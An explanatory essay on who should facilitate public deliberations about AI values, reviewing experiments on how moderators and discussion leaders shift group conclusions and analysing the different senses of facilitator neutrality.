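# Who should facilitate deliberations about the values of AI: neutral outsiders, trained mediators or community members

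## What an AI values deliberation is and what its facilitator does

An AI values deliberation is a structured discussion of how artificial intelligence systems should behave, or how people should build and use them, on questions that require moral judgment as well as facts. Engineers can test how often a chatbot gets a drug dose wrong, but not whether it should tell a user that eating meat is wrong. A facilitator is anyone who guides a group's discussion without being one of its decision-makers. In these deliberations, the facilitator frames the question, gives participants turns to speak and writes down what the group concluded.

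Deliberation is more demanding than conversation because participants learn about a question, exchange reasons and come to a considered judgment, whether or not they agree in the end. The political theorist Simone Chambers emphasized openness to change in her 2003 definition, quoted in *Norms of Deliberation* (Mansbridge, Hartz-Karp and colleagues, 2006). Under that definition, participants are "willing to revise preferences in light of discussion" but don't have to reach consensus.

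Much of the research on facilitators comes from mini-publics. A mini-public is a small group, usually chosen by lot to resemble the population, that deliberates on a public question. Farrell, Curato and colleagues (2019), in *Deliberative Mini-Publics*, treat the lottery as essential because they think election or open invitation puts people in a different frame of mind. According to Grönlund and Setälä, in *Deliberative mini-publics*, a citizens' jury typically has 12 to 26 members who meet for two to five days, while a citizens' assembly has 50 to 160 who meet for twenty to thirty days, spread over weekends. The commissioner, often a government but possibly a company, orders the exercise, sets its question and usually pays for it.

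Suppose an AI company commissions a panel of 60 people, chosen by lot and seated at ten tables of six. The company wants to know whether its AI assistant should state its own view when a user asks if abortion is wrong. The company can't avoid the question, because the assistant has to respond somehow, even if only by declining to answer. Each table has a facilitator, and a lead facilitator runs the whole panel's sessions. Eleven facilitators for 60 people is generous compared with the South Australian jury on the nuclear fuel cycle that Carson describes in *Importance of Facilitation*, which had over 300 members, nearly 20 facilitators and two leads.

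### Before the panel meets

The work starts with wording the question. "Should the assistant state its own view?" calls for a yes or no and assumes that a program has a view to state. "How should the assistant answer?" allows other answers, such as laying out the main arguments or asking the user what prompted the question. The company could also drop abortion and ask about contested moral questions in general. That would probably make the discussion calmer, but it would hide what makes the question hard. Every wording favours some answers over others, but the commissioner or the facilitator has to choose one. Usually the facilitator advises and the commissioner decides.

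The next step is to set the agenda, which covers who will address the panel, in what order and for how long. The first speaker affects how the sixty members see the question. They will see it as one about software if an engineer speaks first, but as one about a woman who has had an abortion if she does.

Somebody also has to set the decision rule. MosaicLab's *Deliberation Dictionary* (2022), a glossary from an Australian facilitation firm, lists full consensus, a supermajority of 80% and a simple majority of 51%, and warns organisers to choose at the outset. On this panel, those thresholds are 60, 48 and 31 people. If 40 members want the assistant to keep its view to itself, that becomes the panel's recommendation under a simple majority but not under the 80% rule.

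*Facilitation in the AI Era* (Beacock and Saltz, 2025) reports broad agreement among professional facilitators that designing the process is most of their work, and that what happens in the room is a small part of it. In February and March 2025, researchers at Jigsaw, a technology incubator within Google, interviewed 22 facilitators on six continents, whose experience ranged from citizens' assemblies to peacebuilding and corporate meetings. The interviewees described themselves very differently (as a pilot, a referee, a "container" that holds the group), but many named designing or looking after the process as their most crucial role.

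They also wanted everyone to agree on a purpose beforehand and the design to follow from it. Beacock and Saltz distinguish conversations meant to change the participants from those meant to gather ideas and those meant to reach a decision. A company that only wants to hear the range of opinion on its assistant has no reason to make the panel vote, but one that has promised the panel a decision needs to do more than collect ideas.

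This is testimony without a count of hours to support it, and many of the interviewees later co-wrote the report. The contents page of MosaicLab's handbook for practitioners, *Facilitating Deliberation*, supports their account, with 56 pages on design decisions and 56 on running the event step by step. This support is not quite independent, since MosaicLab's Nicole Hunter took part in the Jigsaw study. If the facilitators are even roughly right, the question of who should facilitate covers two jobs, designing the deliberation and running it. Even a scrupulous table facilitator works within a design that somebody else made and cannot easily restore an option that the wording excluded.

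### At the table

Once the sixty participants have sat down, the facilitators settle the ground rules for discussion. Farrell and colleagues want these to cover giving reasons, fairness, equal voice and openness to difference, and suggest that participants draft them if time allows. In Extinction Rebellion's *main facilitator* guide, which the climate movement wrote for its own assemblies, the facilitator presents the guidelines and participants approve them by waving their hands.

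Facilitators have to interpret even a mild rule, such as one asking participants to give reasons. Suppose a participant says an AI assistant should call abortion wrong because God forbids it. The facilitator can accept this as a reason and let the table discuss it, or ask for one that people of other faiths could share. If the facilitator does nothing, the most confident person at the table will decide whether it counts as a reason.

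The facilitator also manages turns to speak. To learn what professionals look for, Mansbridge and colleagues paid ten facilitators to watch tapes of small-group deliberations in the United States and mark the good and bad moments, deliberately leaving "good" undefined. One found it very problematic that after an hour and a half, five of sixteen participants had not even been invited to speak. Others wanted facilitators to draw out quiet participants. But another disliked having people raise their hands, because they then keep checking with the chair and stop talking to each other. So when a young man at table four has said nothing for an hour, the facilitator weighs the loss of his opinion against the chance that he has a private reason for silence, which is not small when the topic is abortion.

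Facilitators disagree about how hard to probe people's reasons. Some of those Jigsaw interviewed add complications or play devil's advocate to stop a group from deciding too quickly. Lauren Babcock of Healthy Democracy, an American organisation that runs civic assemblies, is stricter. In a training session that the Commons Library wrote up, she described moderators who uphold the process, never evaluate an idea and hand questions about content back to the group. Under her rule, a facilitator can't play devil's advocate but must still decide whom to ask for more explanation. If the facilitator asks "why?" when a man wants the assistant to give its opinion, but not when someone else says "it should stay out of it", participants soon learn which answer they will have to defend.

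Someone in a deliberation will eventually get hurt or angry. newDemocracy Foundation's *Role of Facilitators* (2020) advises bringing differences to the surface rather than smoothing them over to keep people happy. ASTC, an association of science museums, adds that the conflict may be between participants and the experts or organisers, which puts facilitators between the panel and the people who hired them. The ten people who watched taped discussions for Mansbridge welcomed strong feeling when it deepened the discussion and disliked it when it made people defensive, which is much easier to judge on tape than live. One of them thought the best moment she saw was when two participants challenged another. But none of those groups had conflicts so deep that forceful speech silenced other participants, and a group discussing abortion might. When one participant says that she had an abortion and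 another replies that she killed a child, the facilitator has a second or two to step in, call a break or let the first participant answer.

Summarising may be the facilitator's most influential task. Suppose four people at table four want the assistant to set out both sides of the abortion debate and keep any view to itself. A fifth wants it to say that abortion is wrong, and a sixth wants it to defend a woman's right to choose. "Table four favoured balance" is a fair report of the four, but it omits the one thing the two dissenters agree on, that an assistant which won't take a side is dodging. One of Mansbridge's ten made a related complaint about a facilitator who began "to push too far for common ground". The Commons Library recommends avoiding paraphrase that changes the meaning and recording people's exact words wherever possible. That protects against distortion, but sixty people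 produce far more words than any report can hold, so somebody still has to choose which ones to include.

The last task is to record the deliberation. Extinction Rebellion gives every small group a note taker as well as a facilitator, so that the person guiding the discussion doesn't also have to take notes. Ten sets of notes then have to be combined into one document. Farrell and colleagues describe two ways to do this. Either a secretariat drafts the report and participants get enough scope to correct it, or the participants draft it themselves. A vote is simpler to record, but Carson warns that people find it difficult to change their view once they have voted, so a show of hands on the first afternoon may determine the final result.

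Software can now do some of these tasks, and the facilitator, whether a person or a program, measurably changes what groups conclude. A contributor to Deliberative Democracy Digest's *Matching Facilitation Methods to Deliberative Purposes* thinks it plausible that the same people would write entirely different recommendations with a psychologist as facilitator than with a sociologist.

### Facilitator, moderator, chair, mediator

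Writers in this field use several job titles loosely. Farrell and colleagues, citing the political scientist Claudia Landwehr, say that a facilitator can serve as chair, moderator, mediator and facilitator at one table. It still helps to distinguish these terms.

A chair presides over a meeting and, on a committee, is normally a member who often votes. In a large mini-public, the commissioner may appoint an independent chair for the whole event, who does not have to join any of the small discussion tables. A moderator is a facilitator who mainly manages turns, time and rules. Grönlund and Setälä, who also draw on Landwehr, describe the moderator as an "impartial intermediary" and note that some formats need little more than a passive chair, while others need someone who actively enforces the norms of discussion.

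A mediator helps people in a dispute reach an agreement of their own. The skills overlap with a facilitator's, but the situation differs. Neighbours arguing over a fence can end their dispute by agreeing, because they can bind themselves. Participants in a deliberation about AI values have no authority to settle the morality of abortion on behalf of believers, and the panel can do its job well by reporting a clear disagreement with the reasons on each side. A mediator who seeks a settlement there out of habit may find one that the participants don't hold. According to the Commons Library, a facilitator helps people feel heard and also protects the legitimacy of a public process.

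The tapes are the best evidence here of what facilitators consider good work. Their comments focused mainly on two standards, a good atmosphere in the group and progress on its task. All ten facilitators praised a free flow of ideas. They wanted the facilitator to keep a low profile, and criticised colleagues who offered opinions or, in one commenter's word, were "editorializing". Mansbridge and colleagues observe that theorists, by contrast, look for standards that would make a result legitimate to people who weren't there. Huttunen, in *Facilitators as guardians of inclusion*, reports that Landwehr's most important standard is of this kind. It requires that everyone in the room takes part and that a plurality of opinions is heard.

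The two outlooks can lead to different judgments of the same discussion. A group that is friendly and finishes on time does well on atmosphere and progress, even if its one dissenter never speaks. The ten facilitators in Mansbridge's study would probably have marked it down too, since they cared about inclusion, but according to the study they also worked in a trade where satisfied clients lead to more work.

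### Stake, skill and belonging

People who debate who should facilitate tend to propose a neutral party, a trained mediator or a member of the community. Each proposal answers a different question about the facilitator, so the three are not direct alternatives.

Calling a facilitator a "neutral party" usually means that they don't stand to gain or lose by the answer and haven't already committed to one. Neutrality has other senses too, and how someone behaves while facilitating is a separate question. "Trained mediator" refers to skill, and "community member" means that the participants know the person or at least recognise them as one of their own. Having one of these properties neither guarantees nor rules out having another. Carson also prefers facilitators who know nothing about the topic, since it is easy to lead a group without meaning to. Knowing nothing about a topic is different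 from having no stake in it, and is more common for some topics than others. Many people know nothing about how companies train AI assistants, but it would be hard to find an adult who knows nothing about abortion.

Suppose the company draws its sixty from a single city. These people could all apply to run table four:

| Who | Stake in the answer | Skill | Belonging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional facilitator from abroad | None apparent | Trained | None |
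| Trained local resident with no public position on abortion | None apparent | Trained | Lives among the participants |
| Untrained outsider, such as a student hired for the weekend | None apparent | None | None |
| Employee of the AI company who runs its workshops | Works for the commissioner | Trained | None |
| Volunteer from a local church | Committed to one answer | Learned by doing | Known to some at the table |
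| Retired local mediator who campaigns for abortion rights | Committed to one answer | Trained | Well known in the city |

The retired mediator is trained and belongs to the community, but half the participants may distrust her. The student has no apparent stake and will probably soon lose control of the discussion. Facilitators also need the right kind of skill. Carson reports that newDemocracy once had to replace a facilitator mid-process with someone who better understood public deliberation, and warns that experience with focus groups or public meetings doesn't automatically carry over.

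Belonging is the hardest of the three to define because it depends on the group in question. The church volunteer shares a community with the believers at table four but not with the others there. People chosen for a panel by lot are strangers, and unless they share a city or a faith, they may have no common community from which to choose a facilitator.

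## How much a facilitator changes what a group concludes

The choice between the six applicants to facilitate table four matters only if the table would reach a different conclusion with a different facilitator. The facilitator effect is the part of a group's result that would have differed under another facilitator. Researchers can't put the same people through the same discussion twice, so they compare many groups and randomly assign each one a facilitator or a style of facilitation. If groups with different facilitators or styles then differ by more than chance would explain, the facilitation is the likely reason.

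Facilitators can influence a group through how they frame the question, manage turns and summarise, and also by stating an opinion or revealing one through nods and tone of voice. There is fairly direct evidence on the effect of stated opinions, but little on the effect of summaries.

### A moderator who takes sides

Spada and Vreeland (2013), in *Who Moderates the Moderators*, tested the effect of moderators' stated opinions on the 107 students of an introductory politics course at Yale University. The students decided part of their workload by majority vote. They first chose between three short papers and one short paper plus a long one, then between a single cumulative final exam and a midterm followed by a non-cumulative final. The results were binding on the whole class, and the students didn't know they were in an experiment.

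The students split at random into 24 groups of four to six and recorded their preferences in a confidential survey. Each group then discussed each question for 15 minutes and voted by secret ballot. Twelve graduate students moderated, following randomly assigned scripts. Some scripts were neutral, while others had the moderator argue for one option at the start, halfway through and at the end. Moderators with these persuasive scripts also nodded when students agreed with the script and shook their heads when students disagreed, but could do nothing else to persuade anyone. For example, moderators arguing for the long paper began by advising students that three short papers need three separate ideas, and that ideas are the hardest part.

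The table shows how many students favoured the less popular option in each vote, which was the long paper in the first and the cumulative exam in the second.

| Moderator's script | Long paper, before | Long paper, after | Cumulative exam, before | Cumulative exam, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 8 of 41 | 7 of 41 | 5 of 49 | 3 of 49 |
| For the less popular option | 4 of 32 | 12 of 32 | 1 of 27 | 5 of 27 |
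| For the more popular option | 4 of 34 | 1 of 34 | 4 of 31 | 0 of 31 |

The long paper got 17% of students' votes under neutral moderators and 37.5% under moderators who argued for it. In the exam vote, support for the popular option was 94% under neutral moderators and 74% under moderators who argued against it, because some students switched sides and two said they were indifferent. Spada and Vreeland trust this second vote less, since the first discussion may have affected it. Moderators who backed the popular option had less effect, but they had few people left to persuade.

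None of this turned a minority into a majority. Even where the moderator argued for the long paper, 20 of 32 students voted against it, and the whole class chose short papers by 87 to 20. A shift of 20 points would matter more on a closely divided question or under a rule that requires more than a simple majority. On the AI company's panel of sixty, it would be twelve people. If 40 members wanted the assistant to keep its view to itself, and the facilitators at all ten tables shifted opinion that far in their favor, support would rise to 52, above the 48 that an 80% rule requires. If only the facilitator at table four did this, support would rise by about one vote.

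The 20-point estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from just above zero to 41 points. The calculation also treats each student's vote as independent, although groupmates spent 15 minutes influencing each other. Spada and Vreeland justify this by noting that they formed the groups at random, but random assignment only keeps groupmates from being more alike than strangers before the discussion. A correlation of only 0.1 between groupmates' votes would take the lower end of the interval below zero. When the researchers adjust for what each student wanted beforehand, the estimate is 23 points, and its interval would stay above zero after the same correction. When they also adjust for students' characteristics and the balance of opinion in each group, the estimate rises to 57 points. They suggest that a moderator may be especially good at protecting a minority from group pressure.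 The increase could also mean that the size of the effect depends heavily on the statistical model, so the direction of the finding deserves more confidence than any particular number.

We also can't tell from the experiment whether the students responded to the moderator's endorsement or to the argument, because every partisan moderator supplied both, along with the nods. Partisan moderators also spoke more, since the neutral script had nothing to read at the halfway point. The distinction matters because deliberation is meant to let people change their minds when they hear a good reason, and needing fewer ideas is a good reason to prefer the long paper. Nobody would have objected to a student making that argument, but a student would have had to compete for a turn and couldn't have counted on speaking first and last. Even if the arguments accounted for the whole effect, the moderators were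 using their position to give one side's arguments the best slots.

Spada and Vreeland suspect that moderators have more influence in many real deliberations than they had at Yale. The Yale moderators complained that their script paralysed them, and the students understood the options and already had preferences. One of the researchers had watched the weekly meetings of a council in Porto Alegre, Brazil, through which residents help decide how to spend the city's budget. Moderators there interrupted and shouted, and warned participants that critics of the city government would get no money for their projects.

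The effect may also be smaller on a moral question. Someone who has opposed abortion for thirty years is unlikely to change her mind because a facilitator nods. But the company is asking its panel what an AI assistant should say about abortion, and many members will probably arrive without a settled view on that, so they may be easier to sway than the students were.

Participants may also defer to a facilitator who seems to know about AI. Spada and Vreeland report that J. Y. Park adapted their method for a laboratory experiment in 2012 and found that moderators had more influence when participants thought them more expert. On an AI panel, a facilitator who can explain how companies train assistants is useful, but that knowledge gives her no special authority on whether an assistant should take sides on abortion, and participants may not make that distinction. This supports Carson's preference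 for facilitators who know nothing about the topic more than it supports merely asking facilitators to withhold their opinions, since people can recognise an expert who never gives an opinion.

### Turns and the amount of intervention

Some of the Yale groups also had a strict speaking rule: everyone had to have a chance to speak before anyone spoke twice, and the moderator cut off long turns. In the first vote, this rule raised support for the long paper by about 17 points, whichever script the moderator was reading. Open advocacy had only a slightly larger effect, though most facilitators would consider the speaking rule fair. A plausible reason for the rule's effect is that students in the minority could make their case before the majority had settled the matter.

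In the exam vote, the estimated effect again favoured the less popular option but was too small to distinguish from chance. Spada and Vreeland suggest there were too few students in the minority for the rule to help. They also kept each group's rule the same for both discussions, so the second vote isn't an independent test. Still, if one facilitator enforces turns and another lets people talk freely, their groups could reach different results without either facilitator favouring a side.

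How active a moderator is seems to matter less than which side they take. *Does Discussion Group Composition Affect Policy Preferences* (Farrar, Green and colleagues, 2009) reports three randomised experiments run inside Deliberative Polls in 2004 and 2005. A Deliberative Poll surveys a sample of the public before and after they receive information and take part in moderated small-group discussion. In the second and third experiments, the researchers told some moderators to be active and others to be passive. This made no difference to participants' opinions, according to *The Effect of Discussion Group Composition on Policy Preferences*, a summary by J-PAL, a research centre that specialises in randomised trials.

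This is consistent with the Yale result. The moderators in the polls kept their views to themselves, so the experiment varied only how much they intervened. An active moderator who draws out quiet people on both sides isn't pushing the group in any particular direction. The polls may also have protected participants from influence more generally. Across all three experiments, the opinions of others in a discussion group affected a participant's own on only 4 of 34 questions. J-PAL notes that the design couldn't show which features of the polls were responsible.

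Even a neutral moderator may affect a group's opinions. In a 2005 experiment that Spada and Vreeland also describe, John Fulwider randomly assigned groups to deliberate with or without a moderator and found that people changed their opinions more often with one. Spada and Vreeland conjecture that moderators may also keep groups from becoming more extreme. In laboratory studies, groups without moderators tend to become more extreme as they talk, but groups in Deliberative Polls generally don't. Professional moderators often have training in conflict resolution and want participants to have a pleasant day, so they may discourage extreme positions without intending to. Other differences between the polls and laboratory discussions, such as the polls' briefing materials, could explain the contrast equally well. But if most professional moderators do discourage extreme positions, comparing them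 with one another won't reveal the effect.

### Comparing leaders across a country

In the Yale experiment, twelve moderators read from scripts, and Spada and Vreeland found no differences between the moderators. Who moderates matters more when there is no script. São Tomé and Príncipe, an island state off the west coast of Africa, held a National Forum on its economic priorities in which 148 groups met at 56 sites. The organisers randomly assigned discussion leaders to the meetings. These leaders came from civil society organisations and public office, so they had some standing of their own. In *The Role of Leaders in Democratic Deliberations*, Humphreys, Masters and Sandbu (2006) report that on many questions, over a third of the variation in the groups' answers depended on who had led the discussion.

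This figure, called R squared (R²), is the share of the spread in groups' answers that comes from differences between leaders. Suppose each group names a preferred tax rate. Statisticians measure the spread by squaring each answer's distance from the national average and adding up the squares. Some of the spread arises because one leader's groups name higher rates on average than another's. The rest comes from differences between groups that had the same leader. R² is 100% if each leader's groups all give the same answer but that answer differs from leader to leader, and zero if every leader's groups have the same average.

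Even if leaders had no influence, chance alone would put the share of variation attributed to them well above zero. If a leader ran four groups, their average rests on only four answers, and such averages will differ by chance. With k leaders and n groups, the expected share from chance is (k − 1)/(n − 1). If every leader ran just one group, the share would be 100%, because the leaders' averages would be the groups' answers. In São Tomé, there were 148 groups and between 30 and 40 leaders for each question, so the expected share from chance is between 29/147 and 39/147, or 20% to 27%. This is more than half of the reported third.

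The usual correction subtracts the share expected by chance, c, and rescales the remainder as (R² − c)/(1 − c). This reduces a raw share of one third to between 9% and 17%. Humphreys and colleagues still found statistically significant leader effects at the 5% level for seven of twelve outcomes after allowing for differences between locations. If leaders had no effect, we would expect fewer than one of the twelve to pass that test.

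It is hard to judge from a share of variance how often leaders get their way, so Humphreys and colleagues offer a simple model. A group has two options and, left alone, would choose the first with probability q. A fraction α of leaders favours that option. A leader who dislikes the group's choice manages to overturn it with probability β. The overall probability that a group ends up with the first option is then p = (1 − β)q + βα, and the share of variance works out as:

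R² = α(1 − α)β² / [p(1 − p)]

The share, R², can never be larger than β, so it is a lower bound on the leaders' power to overturn a choice they dislike, and the true figure may be much higher. If leaders are evenly divided and groups left alone would be too, R² equals β². A corrected share of 9% to 17% would then mean that leaders overturned 30% to 41% of the choices they disliked.

The formula also can't detect influence that pushes every group in the same direction. If all the leaders favour the same option, α is 1 and R² is zero, no matter how much power they have. Humphreys and colleagues accept that they can't measure the total effect of leadership, because the forum had no leaderless groups for comparison. Suppose an AI company hires eleven facilitators who all think AI assistants are broadly a good thing. The ten tables might produce very similar reports, and the company might wrongly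 take the agreement as proof that the facilitators hadn't influenced anyone. Rotating the facilitators between tables wouldn't help, since each table would get another person with the same outlook.

Spada and Vreeland say that the groups in São Tomé moved towards their leaders' preferences. But the researchers recorded those preferences a week after the meetings, so the groups may have persuaded the leaders. For that to explain the results, leaders would have to be both very influential and very easily influenced. Humphreys and colleagues call the argument convoluted but admit that they can't yet dismiss it.

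The leader's gender also made a clear difference to groups' answers on two issues, and the leader's age did on another two. A facilitator can learn to hide an opinion and share out turns evenly, but participants will still see the facilitator's gender and age.

### Changing minds or changing the record

The leaders in São Tomé ran the discussions and also reported their results. They could have affected a group's recorded answer by persuading people, discouraging some from speaking up, or reporting something the group hadn't quite said.

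The researchers also surveyed people individually before and after the forum, and on almost every question found no significant shift in any one direction. The exception was the preferred tax rate, which fell from 16% to 11% on average, though the median stayed at 10%. This suggests that leaders may sometimes have changed a group's official answer without changing what its members privately thought. The evidence is weak, though. Leaders who pulled their groups in opposite directions would leave the national average unchanged, and Humphreys and colleagues point out that people may have repeated their earlier answers to appear consistent. They propose that future experiments separate moderating from reporting.

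At Yale, the secret ballot ruled out misreporting, so the moderators must have influenced the votes. A panel that produces only a written summary has no such safeguard. If table four's facilitator writes that the group "favoured balance", the company can't tell whether she persuaded the two dissenters, intimidated them or left them out of the summary. A private vote at the end of the discussion, even an advisory one, would let the company compare her summary with what the six people chose.

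### An unintended slant towards AI

Facilitators who try hard to be fair can still frame a discussion in a way that favours one side. In September 2026, Tim Davies facilitated an hour-long discussion of AI with about thirty women aged between 40 and 80 in a village hall in Gloucestershire, England. They belonged to the Randwick branch of the Women's Institute, a network of local women's groups. Davies describes the session in *Trialing a Community Conversation on AI for the Citizens' Track*. He ran it to try out materials for a project that supports community discussions of AI around the world.

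Davies gave a short talk on five possible futures, including a jobs crisis and a revolution in health and education. He tried to balance hopes and fears for each, but he was uncomfortable leaving the group with a fear, partly because he worried that frightened people feel powerless. So he tended to mention the fear first and the hope second. One participant told him afterwards that this order had made the presentation of AI too positive.

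He then asked each table to discuss a "protopian" future for an area such as education or work, meaning one of gradual progress. He wanted to keep the discussion away from the extremes of paradise and catastrophe. Some participants felt that he was pushing them to engage with AI and wasn't open to people who wanted to resist or reject it. Their objection was reasonable, because a group that starts by imagining gradual progress with AI in schools has already skipped the question of whether schools should use it.

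The earlier part of the session may have leaned the same way, although Davies doesn't mention complaints about it. He had an AI tool write a brief history of AI for the group and print it on a small receipt printer. The history compared machine learning to studying knitting patterns and ended with chatbots that write poems and brainstorm craft designs. It covered early disappointments with the technology but no harms to people. Davies used it partly to get the women talking about the tool's assumptions and stereotypes, which is fair, but a successful demonstration still promotes the technology, whatever the facilitator says about it.

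Davies was the only facilitator and all six tables heard the same introduction, so comparing the tables couldn't have exposed the slant. There was also no second session with a different introduction, so it's unknown whether the women would have reached other conclusions. Fifteen of the 31 participants handed in a written message for industry, government or their community, but the group ran out of time to discuss the messages or vote on them. For future sessions, Davies is considering using quotations from named people on different sides of each debate. He may also add a handout of things people can do about AI, from learning to write better prompts to resisting it.

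## What neutrality asks of a facilitator and the case for it

Davies wanted to be fair to the women in the village hall, but some of them still felt he was pushing them towards AI. Calling a facilitator neutral can mean any of four things. Neutrality of aim means the facilitator isn't trying to help any view win. Neutrality of treatment, which many writers call impartiality, means she applies the same rules to everyone. Neutrality of effect means no view gains from the way she runs the discussion, and neutrality of appearance means participants can't tell what she thinks. Davies seems to have been neutral in aim, but probably not in effect.

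### How the four senses come apart

Suppose the facilitator at table four gives every speaker two minutes. Her aim and her treatment are both neutral. But a speaker who wants the assistant to stay out of the abortion debate can say so in five seconds, while the man who wants it to call abortion wrong has to explain why a company's product should take a religious position. He runs out of time, so the equal limit helps the other side. The strict speaking rule at Yale also seems to have helped one side.

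Another facilitator privately wants the assistant to keep quiet about abortion. She never states or shows her opinion, but she always calls on the best speaker for her side last. Participants should probably fear this combination of a neutral appearance and a partisan aim most, because it gives nobody at the table grounds for complaint.

A third facilitator is careful to give everyone a turn but may still seem biased because she wears a small crucifix or raises an eyebrow at the wrong moment. For *Neutrality in Mediation*, Douglas (2008) interviewed ten mediators at a community mediation service in Brisbane. One had learned that the slightest raise of an eyebrow could make a party say, "You don't think that's a good idea." A facilitator may never find out that she has given this impression, because people who think a mediator is biased very rarely say so during the hearing, according to Garcia,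 Vise and Whitaker in *Disputing Neutrality*. The researchers happened to videotape one such accusation in a small-claims case.

The crucifix could also mislead participants about the wearer's views on the panel's topic, which is what an AI assistant should say about abortion, not whether abortion is wrong. A devout Catholic might want the assistant to stay silent because she doesn't trust software companies with moral questions, but participants who saw her necklace could assume she wants it to take a position.

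Neutrality of effect is the hardest kind to define because it needs a benchmark. A workable one is that the group would have reached much the same conclusion under any other competent facilitator. The opinions people arrived with can't be the benchmark, because when deliberation works, people may change their minds after hearing a good reason, and one view gains support. A discussion without a facilitator can't be the benchmark either, because the most confident person often wins those. A facilitator can promise a neutral aim and neutral treatment, and try not to show her reactions, but she can't observe whether her effect is neutral while running a discussion. Only someone who compares many groups can begin to check that, and even that comparison misses a bias that all the facilitators share.

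### Four arguments for neutrality

One argument for neutrality is that the company asked the panel for a recommendation and hired the facilitators only to run the discussion. The facilitators were given no say in the recommendation, so they shouldn't use their job to get one by steering the panel. Mediators reason similarly. One whom Douglas interviewed said, "I don't own the problem. I don't own the solution."

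The comparison with mediation is imperfect, since the sixty participants have a say only because the company allows them one. Still, the facilitators have even less claim to a say. The argument for neutrality would be much weaker if the participants had chosen their facilitator knowing her views and wanting to hear them.

A different argument rests on equal standing. *Can Deliberative Democracy Work in Hierarchical Organizations?* (Pierce, Neeley and Budziak, 2008) quotes the philosopher Bruce Ackerman, who proposed that people may not justify their power over others by claiming that their idea of the good is better than a fellow citizen's, or that they are superior people. A facilitator has some power, because she gives out turns and writes the summary. She shouldn't use it to help one side on a moral question, because her justification will usually be that this side is right, which is the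 kind Ackerman rules out.

A facilitator can therefore test an intervention by asking whether she could justify it to the person it goes against. She could tell someone that he has had four minutes and another participant has had none, but she couldn't object that his reason comes from scripture unless the group had agreed to a rule about such reasons. Ackerman was writing about the liberal state, though, and a participant can leave a deliberation more easily than a citizen can leave a state. Critics also argue that some moral views don't deserve this protection, since some questions seem settled.

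Commissioners probably care most about the practical argument for neutrality. People are readier to join a deliberation and accept its result if they think it is fair, and they won't think so if the facilitator takes sides. Sprain and Carcasson (2013) make this argument in *Democratic engagement through the ethic of passionate impartiality*, drawing on their experience with the Center for Public Deliberation at Colorado State University, which trains students to facilitate local meetings. They expect citizens to stay away if the outcome seems predetermined or the facilitator seems to be telling them what to think.

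Pierce and his colleagues tested part of this. Over 500 students, faculty and administrators at the University of Dayton spent half a day discussing how to improve academic life there. The researchers randomly assigned participants and moderators to 39 groups averaging 10 to 12 members. In 17 groups, a trained moderator remained neutral, stayed out of the argument and encouraged everyone to take part. In the other 22, the moderator joined in, took sides and did nothing to broaden participation. Afterwards, 430 people rated survey statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

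People with neutral moderators were less likely to say that a few individuals had dominated, with an average of 2.01 against 2.40. They agreed more strongly that the group had valued everyone's opinions equally, with an average of 3.60 against 3.36. Both differences are statistically significant, but Pierce and colleagues, like Spada and Vreeland, treated responses from members of the same group as independent, so the evidence is weaker than it would be from 430 independent surveys.

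The experiment also can't isolate the effect of neutrality, because the two kinds of moderator also differed in whether they joined in and whether they drew people out. The last difference alone could explain why fewer people complained of domination. The partisan moderators did better on some questions. Their groups became more convinced that professors and administrators cared about students' views, while opinion in the neutral groups barely moved. The average changes on all five before-and-after questions add up to 1.35 points for the partisan moderators and 1.11 for the neutral ones, after correcting a sign error in the published sum.

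The researchers also didn't ask whether people would have refused to join under a partisan moderator, or whether they accepted their group's conclusions. So the experiment suggests that a package of measures including neutrality makes a discussion feel fairer, but it leaves the rest of the argument untested. Even if the whole argument is true, it mainly supports appearing neutral, which the facilitator with the poker face already does.

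The last argument for neutrality is about evidence. The company wants to learn what the public values, and a table's recommendation is evidence of that only to the extent that it came from the people at the table. If the facilitator steered them, the company is partly learning what she values. The company therefore needs facilitators who don't change the result.

A made-up example shows how much a facilitator's steering can weaken a recommendation as evidence of what the public wants. Suppose a group left to itself would recommend silence on abortion 70% of the time if most of the public wanted silence, and 30% of the time if most didn't. If the company starts out thinking these two cases equally likely, one recommendation of silence should raise its confidence that most of the public wants silence from 50% to 70%. Now suppose the facilitator favours silence and imposes it half the time,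 whatever the group thinks. The group will then recommend silence 85% of the time in the first case and 65% in the second, so the same recommendation should raise the company's confidence only to about 57% (0.85/(0.85 + 0.65)). A recommendation against silence would be as informative as before, because the facilitator never imposes one.

A facilitator who biases the discussion by accident damages the evidence as much as one who does so deliberately. This argument therefore requires her effect on the discussion to be neutral, whatever her motives, and that is the kind of neutrality she is least able to guarantee.

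### Whether an impossible standard is any use

The most common objection is that nobody can be neutral. For *Practice and Paradox*, Cobb and Rifkin (1991) taped more than 30 sessions at community mediation programmes in western Massachusetts and interviewed 15 mediators. They argue that the idea of neutrality is circular. To be neutral, a mediator needs an objective position, free of attachment to any side, but believing that such a position exists already assumes that someone can be neutral.

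They also find a contradiction in how mediators are supposed to avoid bias but also keep an equal distance from both parties. If one party is more articulate, keeping an equal distance means giving the other more help. Neutrality then becomes, in a phrase Douglas quotes from them, "the active process by which bias is used to create symmetry". In *On Toward a New Discourse for Mediation*, Feer (1992) replied to a related article by Rifkin and others, arguing that equal distance shouldn't count as part of neutrality.

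Separating the four senses of neutrality removes much of the paradox. Equal treatment of unequal people can produce unequal effects, so a facilitator can't always achieve both equal treatment and equal effects, but that doesn't make either impossible on its own. A facilitator with private opinions can still be neutral in aim and treatment. For example, one who opposes abortion can ask everyone "why?" in the same tone. The objection is much stronger against neutrality of effect, since almost anything a facilitator does may influence the result.

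Defenders of neutrality often reply that a standard can guide people who never fully meet it. The Brisbane mediators seem to use neutrality this way. They accepted that their reactions and preferences intruded, and said they watched for them. One would ask whether an intervention was for the parties' benefit or the mediator's own. When one party took 80% of the talking time, another mediator would try over a couple of hours to give the quieter party more chances to speak, and added, "They might not take it. In which case I've done my job." But these ten mediators volunteered from a panel of over 100, and Douglas interviewed them without observing their sessions, so their accounts show that mediators use the standard to think about their work but not whether it makes them fairer.

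The reply also works only where coming closer to the standard is an improvement. It clearly is for neutrality of treatment, because a facilitator who probes both sides equally nine times out of ten is fairer than one who does so half the time. Coming closer to neutrality of effect may not be an improvement, because the obvious way for a facilitator to reduce her own influence is to say nothing, which lets the loudest person dominate the discussion.

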